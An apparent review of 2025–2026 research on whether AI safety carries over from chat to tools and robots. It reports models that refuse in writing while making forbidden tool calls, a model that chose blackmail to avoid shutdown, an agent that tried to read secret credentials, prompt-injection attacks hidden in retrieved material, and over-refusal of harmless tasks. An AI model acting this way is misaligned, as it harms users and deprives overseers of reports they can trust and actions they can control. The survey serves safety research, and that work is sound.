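Small changes are easier to survive than large ones, and *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this as a bound. If the environment's behaviour and its dangers change gradually, the probability of a safety violation after a change of size $\delta$ is at most

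$$p_0 + L\delta$$

where $p_0$ is the probability before the change and $L$ measures how sensitive safety is to it. With $p_0 = 1\%$ and $L = 0.2$, a change of 0.1 allows 3% and a change of 1 allows 21%.

*CORMA* (2026) trains an agent from recordings to respect several safety limits at once, then evaluates it on combinations of limits not seen in training. It was the only method tested that stayed within the limits on all nine tasks, but the new combinations differed only slightly from those in training.

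*SPiDR* (2025) addresses the move from a simulator to a real machine, a change developers can anticipate and prepare for. Agents trained only in simulation stayed within their safety limits on two real robots at the first attempt, and the method has a formal guarantee.

In a second group of successes, a separate component checks or corrects the agent's actions, so safety depends less on what the agent has learned. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) builds collision avoidance into the controller that carries out each agent's decisions. The researchers trained groups of three agents, then tested larger groups in the same space with more obstacles. These groups stayed safe, while agents trained by competing methods often failed altogether. *SAFTER* (2026) uses a safety filter during training as well, and its robots coped with new layouts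 in simulation and in the real world. The robots have not yet been tested on uneven ground or with moving obstacles.

Kwon and colleagues added such a filter, which they call a shield, to their diabetes agents without retraining them. The shield forecasts the patient's glucose for up to two hours after each of the actions the agent is most likely to recommend. It uses recent readings to adapt the forecast to the patient. If the predicted glucose is too low or too high, the shield makes that action much less likely.

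The medical limit for low glucose is 70 mg/dL, but the shield acts on forecasts below 80, which leaves a margin of 10 for forecast errors. Kwon and colleagues prove that if the probability of a forecast being more than 10 too high is at most 5%, an action the shield permits keeps glucose above 70 over the forecast period with probability at least 95%. The guarantee holds for a new patient only if the forecasts are this accurate for that patient, and an unannounced meal could make them less accurate.

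In type 2 patients with insulin pumps, the shield raised time in range by about 14 percentage points for two of the better methods, to 93% and 95%. In type 1 patients, the average gain was 6 points. For type 2 patients without pumps, some gains were small and came with larger swings in glucose. The shield did little for the method that had failed on every patient, because it can only choose among the actions the agent proposes. A simple set of fixed rules sometimes did better in that case.

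A filter can also take its rule from the user while the robot is working. In *AnySafe* (2025), the user shows the filter an image of the outcome to avoid. The filter correctly identified a forbidden region that lay between two it had trained on, which three filters with fixed rules all missed. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), the user gives the rule as a sentence, and the filter transferred only partly to new objects, colours and shapes.

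Language model agents can also apply what they learn about safety to new tools. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) addresses attacks whose danger is spread over several turns of a conversation. Its method, ReDiR, learned from 55 tasks involving files and was then tested on eight other kinds of tool, including databases and online shops. Attacks succeeded against unmodified agents 41% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. With ReDiR, the success rate was at most 13.3% for any tool and model.

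In all these successes, something important stayed the same. The agents given new tools faced familiar kinds of attack, and the filters had an explicit limit to enforce in every environment. Slutzky's learners had neither advantage, because the right precaution changed with the task and nobody told them the rule. Most of the successes also come from researchers who tested their own methods and chose which changes to try, as with TS2C's held-out driving scenes.

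An agent given explicit safety rules must still work out which ones apply. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) tests this with a model trained on 50 scenes from homes, kitchens, offices and laboratories. The model had to choose, from 93 safety rules, those that mattered for 150 new combinations of task and scene. It did better than a search for rules whose wording resembled the situation, but still missed many of the rules that applied.

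## From refusing in conversation to acting with tools and robots

Developers teach language models to decline harmful requests mostly through text. The model imitates written examples, and graders reward the replies it writes.

An agent can also respond with a tool call instead of a sentence. Its developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and some inputs to fill in. A surrounding program then carries out the call, perhaps by sending an email or paying a bill. When the model controls a robot, its output may be a program or a few numbers that set the position of the gripper.

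Refusal transfer is whether a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation also refuses when it can carry the request out. The same network produces both text and tool calls, so what it learned about refusing could carry over. But chat training teaches the model to write a refusal in place of harmful text, and a tool call that sends money contains no harmful text. Training without tools also gives the model no examples of refusing by not calling a tool.

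Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that an agent's situation differs from a chat in its inputs, possible actions, interaction with the environment and internal processing. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model would secretly copy itself to avoid being replaced. In a questionnaire, the model reads a short paragraph describing the whole dilemma and is asked for a decision. An agent at work would learn of its replacement from one email about an upgrade, among lunch plans, office chat and a fire safety policy, and nobody would ask it to decide. A good answer to the questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of what the agent would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think current alignment training has the same weakness.

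### The same requests to a robot

In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues tested in October 2026 whether refusal in conversation transfers to robots, using a benchmark called RoboHarm. One of its five tasks asks for a violent act against a doll. The other four sound like ordinary chores and are dangerous only because of the objects involved, such as a sealed container near heat or cleaning products that are unsafe to mix.

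The researchers gave these tasks to seven frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and changed only the interface. The table shows the average refusal rate across all models and tasks. The last four rows come from a simulated two-armed robot.

| What the model had to do | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Write instructions for a user, who names the objects | 73% |
| Write its own plan as the robot's controller, with the objects named | 84% |
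| Write a program that moves the robot, without camera images | 25% |
| Move the gripper step by step, with camera images | 19% |
| Move the gripper, with camera images and a list of the objects | 18% |
| Set the angles of the robot's joints, with camera images | 19% |

A robot might comply simply because it doesn't recognise an object that the text request had named. In the row where the models were given a list of the objects, those that only had to write a plan refused three of the chores 51, 53 and 68 times out of 70. The models that moved the gripper had the same list and never refused any of the three, so missing information about the objects can't explain the difference.

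Six of the models also controlled the gripper of a physical robot, where they refused 18% of 612 trials, compared with 19% in simulation. Two of them, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused none of their 201 trials on the robot, though they had refused 76% and 100% of the text requests.

Three models also controlled the real robot's joints directly, and refused 41% of 252 trials, compared with 31% in simulation. The higher rate doesn't show that joint control makes models more careful, because the two models that never refused didn't take part. Some of the increase came from GPT-6 Astra, which declined half of its trials with one household appliance because it couldn't verify that the appliance was unplugged and cool.

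Most refusals concerned the doll. On the real robot, models moving the gripper refused 70 of 118 doll trials but only 8 of 374 trials of the three chores that the models with the list had never refused. Transfer can also go the other way, since the two Claude models had complied with every user's text request about the doll. Refusal in text therefore did not reliably predict behavior on the robot, even for the most obviously violent task.

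### Why the robots complied

Sun and colleagues read the transcripts from the real robot and found four patterns. In the first, which they call perceptual uncertainty, the model's decision depended on doubt about what an object was. Of 69 refusals of the doll task that came before the robot moved, 35 were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant. These refusals may not show good transfer, because a model that became better at recognising dolls might stop making them.

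In the most common pattern, the model misidentified the object and so missed the hazard. GPT-6 Sol never recognised the doll as a doll. Models also seem to check for danger once, at the start. Only 12 of the 214 refusals came partway through a task, and in 11 of those the sign of danger was already legible in the first camera image.

In a reasoning failure, the model names the object but doesn't work out what will happen to it. Claude Fable 5.1 read the warning labels in 21 of its 22 gripper trials with the cleaning products, and went ahead in 18 of those 21. Models agreed to put the container near heat in 174 runs and mentioned the risk in none of them, although the same models brought it up when asked in text.

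The fourth pattern, alignment failure, is the clearest case of a refusal that didn't transfer. The model identifies the object and understands the action, but doesn't judge the action wrong. On the real robot, GPT-5.6 Sol failed this way with the doll in three attempts. It had refused the same task every time in text, when given the list of objects, but attempted it every time in simulation, when given the same list and control of the gripper.

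Better vision would help a model that misidentifies an object, but not one that reads a warning label and carries on. More refusal training might help the second model, if the training included robots.

The study is small. Each task has only one wording, and each model attempted each task five times per simulated interface, so a single refusal shifts a model's rate on a task by 20 percentage points. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, labelled the simulated trials. Sun and colleagues note that models are more likely to refuse when they suspect a test, so the rates may overstate refusal in ordinary use. Attacking a doll also isn't violent in itself, and a developer could reasonably want a robot to do it, for example to film a scene. The drop from 73% to 19% is large enough to be credible despite these limitations, but the exact rates for single tasks and models are not reliable.

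### The same requests through software tools

Software tools make it easier to run matched tests in large numbers. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three versions: a plain chat question, one that gave the model tools, and one that gave it tools and put it under pressure to use them. Half of the requests were harmless.

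The researchers defined 20 kinds of forbidden tool call, such as requesting protected records or sending an order with a false approval. A short program checked each call against these definitions, so scoring the actions didn't depend on anyone's judgement. The researchers then counted how often a model made a forbidden call in the version with tools when given harmful requests it had refused in the chat version.

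| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe calls with tools | With neutral instructions | With a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R, 7 billion | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

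The third column averages over neutral instructions, instructions with a safety reminder, and instructions that encourage tool use. The last two columns show the neutral and reminder results separately. Reminders reduced unsafe calls in every model but didn't eliminate them in any, and Qwen3's rate was still 39%. Encouraging tool use made little difference in most models, so manipulative wording isn't the main cause of the gap.

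Command R's figure is low mainly because the model used tools less, which also makes it less useful. It called a tool in only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The comparison also isn't perfectly matched, because the versions with tools mentioned particular tools by name and the chat versions couldn't, so some of the gap may come from the wording.

Gupta and colleagues also found that in four of the five models, the internal signal linked to refusing in chat was weaker when tools were available. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented only some of the unsafe tool calls.

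### Refusing and acting at the same time

A model can refuse a request in writing and still carry it out in the same exchange. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured this by giving six frontier models of early 2026 tools for six regulated fields, such as pharmaceuticals and law. Even when the instructions included a safety reminder, they found 219 cases in which a model refused the request in its final answer but had made a forbidden tool call. When the instructions encouraged GPT-5.2 to use tools, 211 of its 266 written refusals came with a forbidden call.

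The wording of the instructions also affected these models. With neutral instructions, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of conversations. A reminder to check that each action was authorised raised this to 73%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with neutral instructions, at 80%, but mostly because it often used no tools. In conversations where a model made at least one call, each of the six avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

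The test is strict. The tools return sensitive data whatever the model asks for, and in four of the six fields any call to a data tool counts as forbidden, so a model that looked at a record before deciding to refuse would fail. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that some of the 219 cases may be exploratory calls of this kind, although 76% of the 219 involved only one forbidden call, which is harder to explain as exploration.

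In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found the same behaviour in seven smaller models with a tool that fetches web pages. When a model fetched the page for a harmful request, it also refused in writing 33.6% of the time. In those cases, a person who read only the final answer would have believed that the agent had done nothing.

An agent can also make the opposite error, giving a harmful answer without using the tool. One of the models, Mistral-7B, fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but 64.5% of its answers to the rest were harmful. A developer therefore needs to check both what the agent writes and what it does.

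### How long safety training lasts

Training on agentic tasks can directly make a model behave more safely, but developers usually then train it further to make it more useful. Earlier studies of chat models found that this further training can weaken refusals, even when it contains nothing harmful. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) asked whether the same happens to agents.

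The test, ToolEmu, has 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most requests are legitimate but risky. In one task, a user asks an agent to increase a patient's medication and doesn't say by how much. Ideally, the agent would look for the missing information or ask for it rather than refuse. But all 19 open-weight models that Plaut tried tended to act at the first opportunity, and one guessed the new dose.

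Plaut took four such models and trained them on pairs of attempts at the same task, rewarding the safer one. A second round of training then rewarded the more helpful attempt. To measure how much safety survived, Plaut compared three versions of each model:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

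where $S$ is the safety score, from 0 to 3. Suppose a model scores 2.5 after safety training alone, 1.5 after helpfulness training alone, and 2.34 after both in sequence. It has kept 0.84 of the one-point advantage, which was the average across the four models. The reverse didn't hold. After a round of safety training, only about 4% to 11% of earlier helpfulness gains remained.

Safety and helpfulness traded off in every version of the training, even when Plaut rewarded both. The trade-off isn't inevitable, because asking for the dose or looking it up first scores well on both measures. OpenAI's GPT-5 models, whose attempts were part of the training data, scored about 2.2 to 2.6 for safety and 2.4 to 2.6 for helpfulness. The open models scored between 1.2 and 1.8 for safety. The four trained models gained on one measure at the expense of the other instead of finding strategies that do well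 on both.

Plaut tested only one training method, one benchmark and fairly small models, and hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was too weak to undo anything. The study still suggests that what a model learns about actions can last through later helpfulness training. It doesn't show that what a model learns in chat carries over to actions. In a discouraging result from November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat remained misaligned in agentic tasks after chat-style safety training.

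### The case for broader training

Researchers disagree about what to do next. Some think the training has been too narrow and that a wider range of examples will fix the problem. Their best evidence comes from Anthropic's work on a test in which a model, acting as an agent in a fictional company, has a chance to do something seriously wrong to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In some versions of the test, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time. Nobody asks the model to do the harmful act, so the test measures whether good conduct transfers to its actions, not only whether it refuses harmful requests.

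Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute the misbehavior to Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They think that in unfamiliar agentic situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

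They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples, similar to the test, in which the assistant resists the temptation to misbehave. The rate of misaligned actions fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also contained the assistant's reasons, drawn from its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and it fell to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

A very different set of examples did equally well with about a twenty-eighth of the text. In these, a person faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant gives a careful answer based on Anthropic's published principles for Claude. The assistant has no tools and makes no decision of its own. Text-only training did transfer to action here, which is some evidence that models don't need to practise every kind of output.

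The reasons probably help because several rules can fit the same examples, as with the learner driver who keeps to 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates the risk of training that leaves the intended rule unclear. Its training included scenarios modelled on the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than later models did.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, adds that more varied training data helped. Anthropic added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that were useless for the task to harmful requests from its chat training. Mixing these requests into the training made the model improve slightly but significantly faster on the test. Anthropic reports that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never resorted to blackmail in the test, but says its checks can't yet rule out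 that Claude would take catastrophic action in some other situation.

Other developers have trained refusal as an action. In the Microsoft paper *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) gave small models a refusal tool and let them write a safety check before any step. Another language model compared pairs of complete attempts and rewarded the safer one, so stopping at once earned more reward than stopping after the damage had begun. On benchmarks unlike the training tasks, Qwen2.5's score for harmful behaviour halved, from 0.18 to 0.09, while its score on harmless tasks rose. Training mostly made Phi-4 refuse less readily. Its refusals of harmless tasks fell from 43% to 19%, but its harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09 and attackers succeeded against it more often.

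Even training on text refusals alone sometimes reduces harmful tool calls. Nawal and colleagues trained their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 ordinary exchanges, with no tool calls. In three models, harmful calls fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, and the models still used the tool for at least 95% of harmless requests. The results for the other four were unclear because those models also used the tool less for harmless requests or began producing garbled calls. The three improved models still made calls for roughly 28% to 51% of harmful requests, and the researchers trained each model only once.

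*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) trains agents on their own failures. In one set of tests, this training reduced the share of harmful requests that agents complied with from 64%–78% to 9%–16%, depending on the type of request. Attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, were harder to prevent. They still succeeded 50% to 59% of the time, down from 77% to 88%.

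*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) points out that most of this work uses structured tools, where the name and inputs of a call show what it will do. An agent that moves a mouse pointer has no such labels to learn from, and neither does a robot. The Claude models in RoboHarm came after Anthropic broadened its training, but they still carried out most of the dangerous chores.

### The case for permissions outside the model

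Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, think that more training is the wrong remedy. Harmful text is harmful whoever asked for it, so a model can learn to recognise it. The harm in an action often lies in a mismatch between what the action does and what the user allowed. If $\text{auth}(a)$ is the authority that an action $a$ uses and $A$ is the authority the user granted, the agent oversteps when

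$$\text{auth}(a) \not\subseteq A$$

The same command to delete an account, for example, is routine when the owner asked for it and disastrous when a stranger did. Li and Zhao argue that a model can't learn the difference because $A$ doesn't appear in what it reads, so training teaches it to react to suspicious words.

In one case, researchers hid a request to delete a user's account in material that an agent retrieved, and presented it as part of a routine test. The original model refused. A version trained to resist such attacks carried out the deletion in 78% of attacks of this kind, because the request contained none of the phrases it had learned to associate with attacks. Models with this training also failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original. Safety training can thus make an agent both less useful and less safe.

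Untrained caution isn't enough either. In another study they cite, models limited themselves to the authority they needed in under 15% of ordinary requests. Broad tools often need fewer inputs than narrow ones, so the most powerful tool is often the easiest to call.

Li and Zhao instead propose a separate program that holds the user's permissions and checks every call before it runs. It can allow the call, narrow it, or pass the decision to a person. Because the program compares the call with a list rather than inferring intent, unusual wording can't get around it. Takeovers and safety filters for robots use the same idea.

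Cartagena and Teixeira tested a program of this kind that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal details from the data that tools returned. With neutral instructions, it reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, by 6 to 31 percentage points. The models attempted forbidden calls as often as before, so the program limited the harm without changing their behaviour.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised an attempt to manipulate it, reasoned that the access controls would decide what the user was allowed to see, and tried to read four secret credentials. The controls blocked the calls, which would otherwise have succeeded. A model that relies on outside permissions is therefore dangerous wherever a developer has forgotten to set them up.

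### Which harms each remedy covers

Li and Zhao's claim that no training can make actions safe is too strong. Blackmail is wrong whatever the user has permitted, and Anthropic's training greatly reduced it. Developers can also write permissions into a model's instructions, which makes $A$ part of its input. The safety reminders in the matched tests were a weak form of this and reduced unsafe calls in every model. They didn't make the models reliable, though, and a program that checks calls works without reminders.

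The case for outside permissions is strong for actions that a developer can define in advance. Gupta and colleagues' scoring program already recognised the forbidden calls it counted, so it could have blocked them. It would also have blocked some harmless work, because 1.4% to 3.4% of the harmless requests with tools triggered its rules.

Permissions are much harder to write for open-ended work, and Li and Zhao list several problems they haven't solved. A developer has to express what the user would allow in situations nobody has thought of, trace which instructions came from a trustworthy source, and decide how much authority an agent passes to other agents it starts. Cartagena and Teixeira add that a series of tool calls can be harmful even if each call is harmless on its own, so a program that checks one call at a time will miss the harm.

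*AgentBoundary* (2026) tested models and complete agent products on 2,787 groups of related tasks. None was consistently good at both finishing authorised work and blocking hidden harm. With a separate component that corrects the agent's reasoning, all ten combinations of model and software finished more authorised work, and eight blocked hidden harm at least as well as before. This component is a third option besides permission lists and further training of the agent.

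RoboHarm is difficult for both programmed checks and training. The robot's owner asked for the chore and has every right to the objects, so a check on authority would allow it. A program could stop the robot only if it recognised the container and knew what heat does to it. The models had that knowledge in text but didn't use it. Broader training might teach them to use it, but Slutzky and colleagues found that precautions extend poorly to new tasks, which suggests that the training would need to cover a wide range of hazards. Sun and colleagues leave the question of how to close the gap between what the models know and what they do to later work.
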